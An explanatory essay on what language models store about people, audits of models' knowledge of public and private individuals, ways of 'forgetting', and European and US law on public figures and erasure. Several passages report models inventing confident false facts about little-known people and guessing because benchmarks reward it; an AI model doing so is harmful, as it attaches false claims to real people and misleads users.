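# Deciding what a language model should forget: private people's data and facts about public figures

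## What does it mean for a language model to know or forget a fact about a person?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers train it on an enormous collection of writing, mostly from the web. Much of that writing is about people, including ministers, footballers, defendants in court cases and the treasurer of a local tennis club. After training, the program can answer many questions about these people without looking anything up. The public has good reason to want some of the answers, such as how a minister voted, but not others, such as a private person's phone number.

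In the European Union, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to erasure, often called the right to be forgotten, which lets them require an organisation to delete their personal data on certain grounds. Personal data means any information relating to an identifiable living person, even if it is already public. A company that keeps customer records in a database can find the right row and delete it. A language model has no such rows, so nobody can judge whether a company has complied without first deciding what it means for the model to "know" or "forget" a fact.

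Three invented people serve as examples here. Anna Keller is a finance minister. The parliamentary record shows how she voted on the budget, and a few web pages mention that she has a medical condition. An unrelated Anna Keller is a nurse whose phone number is on an old page of a sports club she left long ago. Tomas Reed is a former town councillor with a twenty-year-old criminal conviction. The newspaper that reported the conviction still has the article in its online archive.

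### How facts get into the parameters

Privacy International's *Large language models and data protection* explains that training begins with scraping, in which developers use automated programs to download terabytes of text from news sites, blogs, social media and anywhere else they can reach. *Right to be Forgotten in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Finckenberg-Broman and colleagues, 2023) reports that Common Crawl, a public collection of scraped pages, supplied 60% of the training data for OpenAI's early model GPT-3. Such a collection can easily include the club page, the newspaper archive and the parliamentary record.

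The model then works through this text in pieces that are roughly words or parts of words. At each step it computes how probable every possible next piece is. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to make the piece that actually came next slightly more probable. Nobody enters the minister's vote as a separate record. If thousands of articles mention the vote, they produce thousands of small adjustments in the same direction, whereas the single page with the nurse's number contributes very little. Developers don't get a readable list of what the model has learned. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the strategies that the company's Claude models learn in training as inscrutable to their developers.

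A search engine keeps an index that maps words to pages, so its operator can delist a page (stop it from appearing in searches for a person's name) by changing the index, while the page itself stays online. Staufer (2025) points out in *What Should LLMs Forget?* that a language model's parameters, by contrast, contain no direct links back to the training pages. This makes personal data hard to locate in the parameters, let alone erase.

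A language model passes text through a stack of layers, a few dozen in the smaller models, and each layer updates the numbers that represent each word. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) sets out the usual account of how a model stores facts, in which fixed weights inside the layers connect features to one another. When the features for a first name and a surname are both active, the weights activate features for facts associated with that name, sometimes several at once. If this account were complete, an engineer might hope to find the weights for one fact and change them.

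Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, give reasons to doubt that a model retrieves a fact in a single place. They used prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They let only a few chosen layers process Merkel's name, gave the layers in between the corresponding numbers for Bill Gates, and checked whether the model still produced "German". They tested two open models, with 32 and 36 layers. The smallest sets, in which every layer was needed, averaged about six layers in one model and eight in the other. For roughly 80% of the facts, a second, deeper set of layers was also enough to produce the answer. They do not know whether a model ever uses this backup route without such interference. That hardly matters for erasure, because erasing a fact also interferes with the model.

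The format of a question also matters. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, searched for small groups of components that a model needs for one fact in one question format, such as an open question or a multiple-choice question. In one model, for facts about countries' official languages, switching off such a group cut performance on the targeted format by 29% to 89%, but changed performance on the same fact in other formats by at most 8%. An engineer who removes the nurse's number and then checks only with open questions could therefore miss that the model still gives it when asked in another format.

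Some evidence suggests that a model's knowledge of a person is not always scattered. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for single neurons that respond to one person or place, and in one model they found neurons that passed their tests for 131 of 200 well-known names. Reversing the neuron for Barack Obama cut the model's recall score for facts about him from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. This result is striking but of limited help with erasure. The effect was weaker in the other model families, and all 200 names were popular ones, so we can't assume it applies to the nurse. Such a neuron also affects recall of everything about the person, so suppressing the minister's would block recall of the budget vote as well as the medical condition.

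Model families may also differ in where they store facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) locates them mainly in the early feed-forward modules of GPT-type models and in the attention modules of Qwen-type models. This differs slightly from the work of Yona and colleagues, whose clearest neurons were feed-forward neurons in a Qwen model, although a model may not store a fact in the same place it accesses it. The layer, format and neuron experiments all used open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters, and it is not yet known whether the largest commercial models work the same way.

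### Person, property and value

If a model has no record to erase, an erasure request must specify some other unit of information. Staufer proposes a triple of a person, a property and a value, such as (*Tomas Reed, convicted of, fraud*). A person-fact association exists when the model has learned the link well enough that someone can recover it by querying the model.

Staufer also gives a test. Take a sentence such as "Anna Keller was born in Graz", and compare the true town with 100 false ones. For each town *v*, compute L, the negative log-likelihood of the sentence, which is larger the less probable the model finds it. Then repeat this with made-up names that look similar. Staufer's formula includes a further correction for what the model would predict about an unspecified "this person", but at the weighting in the experiments that term cancels out, which leaves:

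score(*v*) = average of L(look-alike name, *v*) − L(Anna Keller, *v*)

The model holds the association if the true town gets the highest score. This means the real name must make the true town more probable than a similar name would, and by a wider margin than for any false town.

Even with a test like this, whether a model counts as knowing a fact depends on how strict the measure is. For well-known people, one 8-billion-parameter model scored 38.8% when it had to be consistent across eleven phrasings, and over 80% when success with any one phrasing was enough. For erasure, the lenient measure seems better, because a stranger who wants the nurse's number needs only one phrasing that works.

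The triple is about one person, but the prompt identifies her only by a name that both Anna Kellers share, and no scoring formula can fix that. Staufer tried to make clear who was meant by adding other true facts about the person to the prompt. This lowered the measured rates in every model.

### Remembered, associated, inferred or invented

A correct phone number in a model's output does not show how the model produced it. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "verbatim memorisation" for cases where a model reproduces a detail exactly when given the words that came just before it in the training data. For example, someone pastes in the opening lines of the club page, and the model continues with the nurse's number.

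Learned association is more flexible because it survives a change of wording. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted biographies of made-up people in the training data of several models, so they knew exactly what each model had trained on. Some models trained on exact copies and others on paraphrases. When the biographies occurred often enough, the larger model trained on paraphrases revealed more details from the name alone than the one trained on exact copies. Blocking word-for-word repetition would do little to prevent this. *Hubble* also found that a model can retain one fact from a document and not another, which is a good reason to count triples instead of pages.

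A model can also infer a fact from cues in the prompt. If asked for Tomas Reed's email address, a model with no data about him can sensibly guess "tomas.reed" at a popular provider. Luo and colleagues measured, in 32 languages, how much of each correct answer the prompt already revealed. About 80% of the email addresses that models got right from a name were Gmail addresses, mostly in an obvious name-based format. Models also got addresses right in this way when those addresses had never been in the training data. The few phone numbers that models got right were all Russian, and in each case the email address in the prompt already contained the digits. Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated the privacy risk. This is convincing as a claim about memory in the models they tested, which had at most 13 billion parameters, but a correct guess still exposes Reed's address. Models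 can nevertheless memorize such details, since Wei and colleagues recovered planted ones with close to 100% accuracy after 16 repetitions, provided that the prompt supplied most of the rest of the biography.

First names invite vaguer guesses, such as about gender or ethnicity. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) treats these associations as patterns across everyone with the name, which don't establish anything about a particular person. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) adds that a name rarely indicates a single, distinct attribute.

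Finally, a model may produce a false "fact". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The explanation is partly statistical. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) uses a distinction between systematic facts, which follow from rules, and arbitrary facts, which a model can only learn by seeing them. Birthdays and phone numbers are arbitrary. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a model fresh from its initial training should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Their reasoning uses an old statistical estimate, in which many items seen only once are a sign of many more not seen at all. Later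 training could teach a model to answer "I don't know", but most benchmarks give no credit for that answer, so a model scores better by guessing.

Familiar names also carry a risk of invented answers. In a Claude model, Anthropic found a circuit that makes the model decline to answer by default, and a "known entity" feature that switches this default off. The feature can fire when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person, and the model then invents an answer. The nurse shares her name with the minister, who is often in the news, so a question about her may well get an invented answer or a fact about the minister. This is a guess, because Anthropic's example involved an unfamiliar name, not a shared one.

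These differences determine which remedies can work. An engineer can remove the nurse's number from the parameters only if it is stored there. If the model guessed an address or invented a conviction, there may be no stored fact to delete, and the company can only try to stop the model from producing it.

### Four things people call forgetting

Suppose the nurse asks a chatbot company to make its model forget her number, and next month the chatbot replies that it doesn't have the number. At least four things could explain that reply.

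The model may never have learned the number, perhaps because the developer kept the club page out of the training data, or because the page was included but left no lasting trace. When Wei and colleagues planted their texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished model no longer retained them. In *Answering the BfDI's questions on personal data in LLMs*, a reply to Germany's data protection authority, the privacy consultant Ted recommends that before each new training run, developers filter out the data of people who have asked for erasure, though this doesn't change the model already in use.

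The company may have removed the number from the parameters, which researchers call unlearning. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned a given forget set, while keeping everything in a retain set. Retraining from scratch without the forget set does this exactly, but it is very expensive. Most methods therefore adjust the existing parameters, which doesn't guarantee the same result.

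Alternatively, the model may still contain the number but be prevented from revealing it. A filter may check each answer before the user sees it. Ted suggests training the model further so that it responds to questions about an erased person as if that person had never been in the data. Output controls like these are comparatively easy to add, but they protect the nurse only while they work. If the company has published the parameters, anyone can run the model without the filter.

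The last possibility is that the company left the parameters unchanged but stopped the system from fetching the club page. Many chatbots search the web while they compose an answer, a step known as retrieval. Blocking a page from retrieval is close to what search engines do when they delist a link. The system can get the same number from retrieval or from its parameters, so blocking one source does not block the other.

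From the outside the nurse cannot tell which of the four she has got. The chatbot's reply is the same in every case.

### Why neither blanket rule works

Deleting all personal data would be the simplest policy and would suit the nurse, but it would also remove the minister's budget vote and Reed's time on the council. A model without such facts could not answer ordinary questions about who governed and how. The policy is also impossible to carry out. As Ted observes, the same string of digits can be a private number, the number of a public office or a timestamp, and often the text doesn't show which. Removing everything that might be personal would badly damage the model and still miss cases.

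The opposite policy is to keep whatever is already public. This would preserve the vote and the council record. It would also preserve the nurse's number, which is still public because a club forgot to take down a page, and the minister's medical condition, even though EU law protects health data more strictly. Reed's conviction would be kept permanently. His case is harder to decide because he once held office but the offence is old, and the answer depends on legal tests that weigh a person's role against the kind of fact and its age.

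Sorting facts by person alone does not work either. The minister is a public figure with a private medical history, and Ted also sees "no clear delineation between celebrities and random people". Sorting by name is worse, because blocking "Anna Keller" to protect the nurse would also block questions about the minister.

A company therefore needs a rule for sorting individual facts about a person, so that it can keep the minister's vote and drop her diagnosis. Without one, it can't say which facts a precise tool should remove. It also needs a technique precise enough to apply the rule, because even a good rule achieves little if the only available tool removes everything about a person. The technique has to work on a model that stores facts in overlapping and partly redundant ways, and that may hold facts about two people under one name.

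## How much do models hold about famous and ordinary people?

Before deciding what a model should forget about the nurse, someone has to find out whether it holds anything about her. Most earlier privacy tests can't show this because, as Staufer points out, they estimated how often a model leaks a type of detail, such as email addresses, across a whole population. In two recent audits, researchers instead tested models on one named person at a time.

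### WikiMem: 200 people with Wikidata entries

Staufer built a dataset called WikiMem from Wikidata, a public database of structured facts that volunteers maintain. It covers 243 properties, from occupation and spouse to blood type and "convicted of", each of which Wikidata records for at least 100 people. WikiMem includes over 5,000 probe sentences with blanks to fill in, such as "[name] was born in [town]", and 100 false alternatives for each property.

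The experiment used only a small part of this. Staufer picked 100 people with a high web presence and 100 with a low one, judging by the page views, length and number of language editions of their Wikipedia articles. The test covered occupation, languages, place of birth, sex or gender, and citizenship, each in eleven phrasings, on 15 open models with 410 million to 70 billion parameters. WikiMem has probe sentences for convictions, but the experiment didn't use them, so the published rates are not direct evidence about a conviction like Tomas Reed's.

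The scoring formula appeared earlier in its short form. In full, for a candidate town *v*, it is:

score(*v*) = [L(this person, *v*) − L(Anna Keller, *v*)] − average of [L(this person, *v*) − L(look-alike name, *v*)]

As before, a lower L means a more probable sentence. The first bracket measures how much the name "Anna Keller" helps the town, compared with an unspecified person. The second measures how much a similar-looking name would have helped it anyway. Suppose the minister was born in Graz, and a model gives these invented values:

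| | Graz (true) | Vienna (false) |
|---|---|---|
| L with "this person" | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| L with "Anna Keller" | 11.0 | 9.5 |
| Average L with look-alike names | 13.5 | 10.0 |
| First bracket | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Second bracket | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Score | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The model gives Vienna a higher probability than Graz for Anna Keller, but it does so for everybody, because Vienna is a much bigger city. Her name raises the probability of Graz more than that of Vienna, and the score measures this effect. If Graz also scores higher than the other 99 false towns, the model passes for this phrasing. Staufer uses the lead over the highest-scoring false town, here 2.0 if Vienna comes second, to calculate a separate measure of the association's strength.

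All the models scored substantially higher for well-known people. The 8-billion-parameter model, a version of Llama 3.1, scored 38.8% for the well-known group and 22.4% for the lesser-known one. A model that ranked the values at random would put the true one first about 1% of the time, so even the lower score is far above chance. The Llama model ranked the true value first at least once for all but three of the 100 lesser-known people.

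Scores for lesser-known people did not rise consistently with model size. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, scored 4.4%, well below most of the others. But in three of the four model families, the largest model scored lower on this group than a smaller one did. The 70-billion-parameter Llama, for example, scored 18.7%. The strength of the associations did keep rising with size. One Mistral model with 24 billion parameters scored only 6.9%, and when Staufer questioned it by hand about five lesser-known people, with hints from their Wikipedia pages, it produced only generalities. Staufer suspects that its developer had filtered the training data.

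### What counts as holding a fact

It isn't entirely clear what 38.8% measures. Staufer defines the rate as the percentage of phrasings that put the true value first, but also writes that a fact doesn't count if even one phrasing fails. Suppose eight of the eleven phrasings succeed for the minister's birthplace. The birthplace would enter the average as 73% under the first definition and as zero under the second. A later paper, *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026), describes WikiMem's rule in a third way, as a majority of phrasings, which would count the birthplace in full.

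The first definition fits the results best. If a fact needed all eleven phrasings to count, a rate of 22.4% would mean that lesser-known people averaged 1.1 facts out of five. Since only three people had none, almost everyone else would need to have exactly one, which seems unlikely.

The lenient count makes a bigger difference. It requires only one successful phrasing, and under it the same Llama model scores above 80% for well-known people. Random ranking would succeed only about 10% of the time, even with eleven tries. Staufer connects this count to the GDPR, under which it matters whether someone could retrieve the data by reasonably foreseeable means. Trying a few phrasings is surely foreseeable, so a company could hardly rely on a strict count.

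Even so, the lenient count can overstate how much a stranger could learn from the model. In the invented example, the model passes the test for Graz, but if someone asked where Anna Keller was born, it would be more likely to answer Vienna. To get Graz, a user would need a list of candidate towns and access to the model's probabilities. A high rate on this test therefore shows that the model has learned something about a person, but not how easily a user could extract it.

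WikiMem's larger gap is that it covers only people with Wikidata entries. It sorts them by their Wikipedia coverage, so even the lesser-known ones are obscure only by the standards of an encyclopaedia. Tomas Reed might just qualify through his years on the council, but the nurse would not, and Staufer leaves people like her to future work.

### LMP2: commercial models and ordinary people

Staufer and Morehouse then tested people outside Wikidata. They also wanted to test commercial chatbots, whose interfaces don't let an outsider score a chosen sentence, so their tool, LMP2 (Language Model Privacy Probe), has the model complete a fragment. For a woman with blue eyes, it sends a sentence such as "Anna Keller's eye color is bl", in up to five phrasings. It also sends versions that each end in one of 20 random two-character beginnings, and checks which completed words recur.

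They first ran this on eight models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini Flash 2.0, Grok-3 and Cohere Command A, plus three small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The test covered 50 features for each of 100 famous people and 100 invented names. They scored a model's "confidence" by how far its answers converged on a single value. Confidence was higher for the famous people than for the invented names, although the difference was small for Gemini Flash 2.0 and the Llama model.

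For famous people, the larger commercial models did much better than the small ones. Their precision, the share of the values they gave that were right, was often above 80% for religion, party membership and sexual orientation. GPT-4o and GPT-5 reached at least 83% for dates of birth, though the automatic scoring accepted answers with a similar meaning, which may have let some wrong dates through. For medical conditions, precision was often below 20%. Such a model would be more likely to get the minister's religion right than her diagnosis, and EU law gives both the same stricter protection.

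The second part of the study involved 303 adults from 19 EU countries. Each entered their full name, chose three of the 50 features, typed in the true answers and judged GPT-4o's output. To save money, Staufer and Morehouse used only that model, which is now several generations old. Its top guess was right 45% of the time overall, and at least 60% of the time for 11 of the 50 features. The table shows some of the best and worst results, and how often participants said the information was already online.

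| Feature | Participants who chose it | Correct | Already online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% | 87% |
| Number of people killed | 8 | 88% | 0% |
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 84% | 44% |
| Native language | 56 | 77% | 66% |
| Eye colour | 54 | 72% | 33% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% | 83% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% | 49% |
| Height | 47 | 0% | 19% |
| Medical condition | 9 | 0% | 33% |
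| Phone number | 4 | 0% | 50% |

The list of 11 features is less alarming than its length suggests. One is the number of people the participant has killed, which eight people chose and for which "0" is a safe guess. Another, awards received, rests on three people. The zero for phone numbers rests on only four people, so it gives the nurse little reassurance. The tests also exclude anything a chatbot could find by searching the web, which might include a home address that the model never learned.

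When Staufer and Morehouse asked participants whether they would want language models to erase or correct personal data generated about them, 72% said yes, but the same participants considered only 4% of the outputs a privacy violation. Hardly anyone had tested the features that people worry about most, which makes these results less contradictory. In a separate survey of 155 EU residents, phone numbers, home addresses and medical conditions caused the most concern, but fewer than 3% of the participants who used the tool tested their phone number or a medical condition. People may reasonably not mind a correct guess about their hair and still want a way to remove more sensitive information.

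### Knowledge of the person or a guess from the name?

A model can guess from the name Anna Keller alone that she is female and speaks German. Much of GPT-4o's success with ordinary people looks like this kind of guessing. Participants who thought their name gave away their national or cultural background reported 50.3% accuracy, against 28.4% for those who thought it did not. The model failed on facts that a name doesn't reveal. It almost never got a date of birth right, even though the probes included the first two digits of the answer. Occupation is perhaps the most telling case, because 25 of the 30 people who chose it said theirs was online, yet GPT-4o got only two right.

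The results for rare names also suggest that the model was not recalling individuals. Accuracy was 45.6% for people who considered their name rare and 50.0% for those who considered it common. If the model were recalling individuals, it should be more accurate for rare names, because fewer people share them.

Staufer and Morehouse think that guessing can't explain all of the correct answers, and they offer two pieces of evidence. The first is that GPT-4o was correct on 60.8% of the features that participants had seen or put online, compared with 32.2% of the others. But this comparison mixes different kinds of feature. Sex or gender, for example, is easy to guess and usually online, so it raises the first figure whether or not the person's page was in the model's training data.

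Their second argument is that GPT-4o was often right about uncommon traits, such as blue eyes, whereas guessing the most common answer would give brown. The probes weaken this argument because they include the first two letters of the participant's true answer, while the random beginnings all come from letter pairs with at least one vowel. Since "bl" has no vowel, it can get into the eye-colour test only through the participant's answer. The tool subtracts the model's output for "this person", which should remove some of this advantage, but it's hard to know how much.

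In a more cautious follow-up, *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) accept that the output alone can't separate memory from guessing, and report that some readers had taken a correct output as proof of memorisation. Memory is the obvious explanation when a model gives a famous person's correct date of birth. The results for ordinary participants are mostly what good guessing would produce, perhaps with some memorised facts about a few people with a larger online presence.

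### Invented facts about little-known people

Most of the eight models in the LMP2 test gave fixed defaults with high confidence for non-existent names, such as "ambidextrous" for handedness or "+1" for a phone number. Staufer and Morehouse also list "bisexual" as a default for sexual orientation. Only the small Mistral model differed, spreading its answers almost evenly over many values.

Defaults like these are harder to catch than the three different birthdays a model gave Kalai and colleagues, because someone who asks about the nurse three times and gets the same answer each time may well take that as confirmation. The nurse has a false claim attached to her name, and such claims have already led to complaints to regulators.

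It is less clear how much a subject's fame affects how often models invent facts. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models fabricated more about a concept the rarer it was in the training data, and adds that models treat non-existent concepts much like rare ones. Newer results vary by model. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), a test on 600 entities of all kinds, 37% of DeepSeek V3.2's statements about the least popular group were correct, compared with 48% for the most popular. GPT-5.4 showed the opposite pattern, with 69% correct for the least popular and 62% for the most popular, though it recalled fewer of the known facts about the obscure ones. Apparently, a model can become more cautious about obscure subjects. Neither test looked at private individuals in particular, so the best direct evidence remains LMP2, where 28 of 30 people did not get their correct occupation. Some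 of the 28 may have seen a message that the tool had found no meaningful association, rather than a false claim.

### Newer models and the missing threshold

The most detailed evidence on newer models is about people who are neither celebrities nor entirely private. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked models about 345 computer scientists. Each model had to name the person's research field and one real paper, system, institution or co-author, or say it didn't know the person. Li put a wider set of 1,400 questions to 201 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The recognition rates below are averages over 140 of those models.

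| Citations of the researcher's work | Average recognition |
|---|---|
| 0–99 | 7% |
| 100–499 | 16% |
| 500–999 | 24% |
| 1,000–4,999 | 38% |
| 5,000–9,999 | 52% |
| 10,000 or more | 59% |

Models clearly hold more about famous people, but no level of fame separates the people they recognize from those they don't. Among researchers, citations and a related measure of academic standing together explained only about 35% of the variation in recognition rates. Many researchers with over 10,000 citations had rates below 25%, while most models recognized a few researchers with only hundreds, usually because their names were attached to a popular tool. A company that wanted to check only requests from people above some level of fame would therefore have no sensible cut-off.

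Names mattered a great deal here, unlike in LMP2. With citations held constant, models recognised 44.6% of researchers with uniquely spelled names and 22.6% of those with common East Asian surnames. One would expect this when a task requires knowledge of an individual. Li also found that the citation database used to check the models had merged some researchers who shared a name.

Li's results on model size are clearer than WikiMem's. Across 93 open models and all the topics in the test, a tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to accuracy. Among models of the same size, newer ones were no more accurate than older ones. New models are therefore more likely to contain obscure facts mainly because they are larger.

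Some of the newest models score lower on Li's questions than their predecessors. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.5%, Opus 4.7 scored 67.6% and Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%. Li attributes most of the decline to more frequent refusals. An answer of "I don't know" earns no credit, so a model can know a good deal more than its score suggests.

Direct questions can miss knowledge even when a model does not refuse. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the passage that came before it in the article. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figure was 99.5% for the most-viewed pages and 94.5% for the least-viewed. Fame had a much larger effect on recall than on storage. Without a reasoning step, the model could reliably answer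 questions about 84.6% of the encoded facts from popular pages and 63.3% of those from rarely viewed ones. Reasoning before answering recovered more of the obscure facts than of the popular ones.

The direction of the question mattered too. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the original text and 74% when the question reversed that order. If the newspaper article names Reed first and the offence second, the model is more likely to answer "What did Reed do?" correctly than "Which councillor committed fraud?" An auditor who tried only the second question might wrongly conclude that the model had never learned about the conviction.

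These were all facts from Wikipedia, so we can't assume the same near-complete storage for a phone number on a sports club's page. The experiments by Wei and colleagues are more relevant to her case because they planted biographies and randomly varied the number of copies, from none to 256. The risk depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the training collection. For example, a model is more likely to memorize a password that appears once if the collection is small. If the nurse's number appears on a single old page in a very large collection, the odds are fairly good that the model hasn't memorized it, but they get worse if other sites have copied the page.

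The same reasoning applies to different facts about one person. Li found that models were much better at giving the names of well-known institutions, such as universities and museums, than their founding years, while for obscure institutions there was little difference. Thousands of pages may mention a famous museum without saying when it opened, so whether a model holds a fact depends on how often pages state that fact. If the same is true of people, the model will have learned the famous minister's budget vote from many pages, but we can infer little from her fame about whether it also holds the diagnosis that a few pages mention.

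## Who counts as a public figure, and which facts about them are public?

If a model holds both the minister's budget vote and her diagnosis, its developer needs a reason to treat the two facts differently. European courts and regulators have looked for such reasons in disputes about newspapers and search engines. Their tests differ in wording and sometimes in result, but most consider the person's role in public life and whether the fact relates to that role.

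### The exception for a role in public life

Google searches for the name Mario Costeja González used to return announcements in a Spanish newspaper's online archive about a property auction to recover social security debts. The announcements were sixteen years old, and the newspaper had published them lawfully. In *Google Spain SL v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that he could nevertheless require Google to remove the links from the results for his name, unless the Spanish court found a special public interest in the announcements.

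The court was applying the GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive, but its reasoning applies to much more than old debts. Searching for a name lets any internet user build a profile of someone from scattered pages, which would otherwise be very difficult. A chatbot that answers "Who is Tomas Reed?" can provide much the same profile. Accurate data that were lawfully published can also become irrelevant or excessive over time, and the person doesn't have to prove any harm. The CJEU concluded that a person's privacy rights override, as a rule, both the search company's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the information under that name. It made an exception where the public interest is stronger because of "the role played by the data subject in public life" (the data subject is the person the data are about), but it did not define such a role.

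Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has declined to start from the same default. In 2019 it considered a woman's complaint that searching for her name online brought up the transcript of a television programme that accused her of treating a dismissed employee unfairly. The court weighed the competing rights equally instead of presuming that hers came first. The nurse would get her phone number removed under either approach, because nobody has much of an interest in keeping it available, but the choice of approach could decide the outcome for Reed.

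Later in 2014 the EU's national data protection authorities, meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, published *Guidelines on the Implementation of the Court of Justice of the European Union Judgment* (2014) to explain how they would apply the ruling. They list thirteen criteria, none of which settles a case alone. The authorities concede that nobody can define with certainty what kind of public role is enough. Their examples are politicians, senior public officials, business people and members of regulated professions. This group is wider than "public figures", by which they mean people whose functions bring some media exposure. As a rule of thumb, they suggest asking whether letting people find the information by searching the person's name would protect the public against improper public or professional conduct.

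Access to the minister's budget vote helps voters judge what she does in office, but access to her diagnosis normally doesn't. The Article 29 Working Party lists details about health and family members as examples of information that is private even for public figures. The rule of thumb may also give the nurse a small public role, because nursing is a regulated profession. If a disciplinary panel suspended her for stealing drugs from a ward, patients would have a good reason to find out. They would still have no reason to find the number on the old club page, and she remains a private individual for nearly every other purpose.

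### How Strasbourg weighs the person and the subject

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is not an EU court, applies the European Convention on Human Rights. In press cases, it gives equal respect to freedom of expression and the right to private life. It decided two German cases on 7 February 2012. In *Von Hannover v Germany (no. 2)*, Princess Caroline of Monaco and her husband complained about photographs of them on a skiing holiday. In *Axel Springer v Germany*, a publisher complained about court orders that restricted its reports on a television actor's arrest and conviction for a drug offence.

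In both cases the judges considered whether the publication contributed to a debate of general interest, how well known the person was and what the report was about, how the person had previously behaved towards the press, and the publication's form and consequences. For the photographs, they also considered how the photographer had taken them. For the newspaper, they also considered how it had obtained the information, whether the information was true, and how severe the penalty was.

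Asking how well known someone is and what a report is about addresses both who counts as a public figure and which facts about them are public. The court draws a basic distinction between facts that can contribute to democratic debate, such as how a politician carries out official functions, and details of the private life of a person who has no such functions. In earlier cases it found no general interest in a president's rumoured marital difficulties or a famous singer's money problems.

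The Strasbourg judges consider fame when deciding who is a public figure. They treated Caroline and her husband as public figures because they were undeniably very well known, whether or not she carried out official duties for Monaco. They treated the actor as one because he had starred in 54 episodes of a popular detective series. He played a police superintendent, which gave the public more reason to take an interest in his arrest. But fame did not make everything about these people public. The judges accepted the skiing photograph because it accompanied an article about the illness of Prince Rainier, Monaco's reigning sovereign, and his family's conduct during it. They noted with approval that the German courts had banned two similar photographs published purely as entertainment.

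The Strasbourg ruling closest to Reed's situation is *Hurbain v Belgium* (2023). In 1994 the Belgian newspaper *Le Soir* named a driver who had caused a road accident that killed two people. A court later convicted him. He served his sentence and obtained formal rehabilitation in 2006. In 2008 *Le Soir* put its archive online for free, and the article came up whenever someone searched for his name. He was a doctor, so the people searching could easily include his patients. The Belgian courts ordered the publisher to anonymise the online article. *Case Law, Strasbourg: Hurbain v Belgium* (Tomlinson, 2023) reports that the Strasbourg judges upheld the order by 12 votes to 5.

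The judges set out seven criteria for old articles in online archives. The last column applies them to Reed, assuming that his conviction was for fraud.

| Criterion | The driver | Tomas Reed |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the information | A tragic but unexceptional accident | A criminal conviction for dishonesty |
| Time elapsed | 16 years before his first request | 20 years |
| Present interest | Little more than a road safety statistic | Depends on the link with the council |
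| How well known, and conduct since | Unknown to the public, avoided the media | Formerly in local office |
| Harm from continued availability | Patients and colleagues could find it | He would have to show it |
| Accessibility | Free and easy to find by name | Still in the online archive |
| Effect on press freedom | Original print archive intact | Less direct if only a model forgets |

Reed's case depends mostly on whether his conviction is still of public interest. If he defrauded the council while serving on it, the conviction is part of the record of how he used public office, and a local historian or voter could reasonably want it under his name. If he made a false insurance claim before he ever stood for election, his name adds little to the story after twenty years. The court has also refused such requests. In a German case, it allowed media archives to keep the names of two people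 convicted of murdering a well-known actor, partly because they had gone to the press themselves to get their case reopened. In *Hurbain*, it held that rehabilitation alone does not entitle anyone to be forgotten.

The driver had to show serious harm because he wanted to change a newspaper's archive, whereas Costeja González did not have to show any because he asked only for the removal of search links. The Strasbourg judges explained that a publisher's work is central to what free expression protects, while a search engine mainly helps people find information and assemble profiles. They also worried that publishers who expect such requests will start leaving names out of new articles.

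Spain's Constitutional Court reached a compromise in the case of two people whose drug offence was thirty years old. It ordered the newspaper to stop its own search engine from finding the article by their names, but left the names in the text, since a reader could still find the article by topic or date. A comparable result for Reed would be a model that can describe both Reed and the fraud case but does not connect them.

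### What the American categories were built to decide

US courts also distinguish public figures from private individuals, but they do so to decide how much fault on the publisher's part someone suing for defamation must prove. The U.S. Supreme Court considered this question in *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), after Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer, sued a magazine publisher for defamation, that is, for false statements that damaged his reputation.

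An all-purpose public figure is so famous or influential that the person counts as public in every context. A limited-purpose public figure has entered, or been drawn into, a particular controversy and counts as public only for the issues involved. To win a defamation suit, both kinds of public figure, like government officials, must show by clear and convincing proof that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Everyone else is a private individual, and states may let private individuals win damages on a lower standard, such as negligence, as long as the standard requires some fault.

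The categories therefore determine when someone must pay damages for a falsehood. The nurse's real phone number is true, so defamation law doesn't cover it. The court's reasons for the categories also apply only partly to true facts. One was that public figures have better access to the media and can contradict a lie, but media access can't make strangers forget an address. The more important reason was that people who seek office or prominence accept closer scrutiny. This applies to Reed, who once ran for office, but it doesn't settle how long the scrutiny should last.

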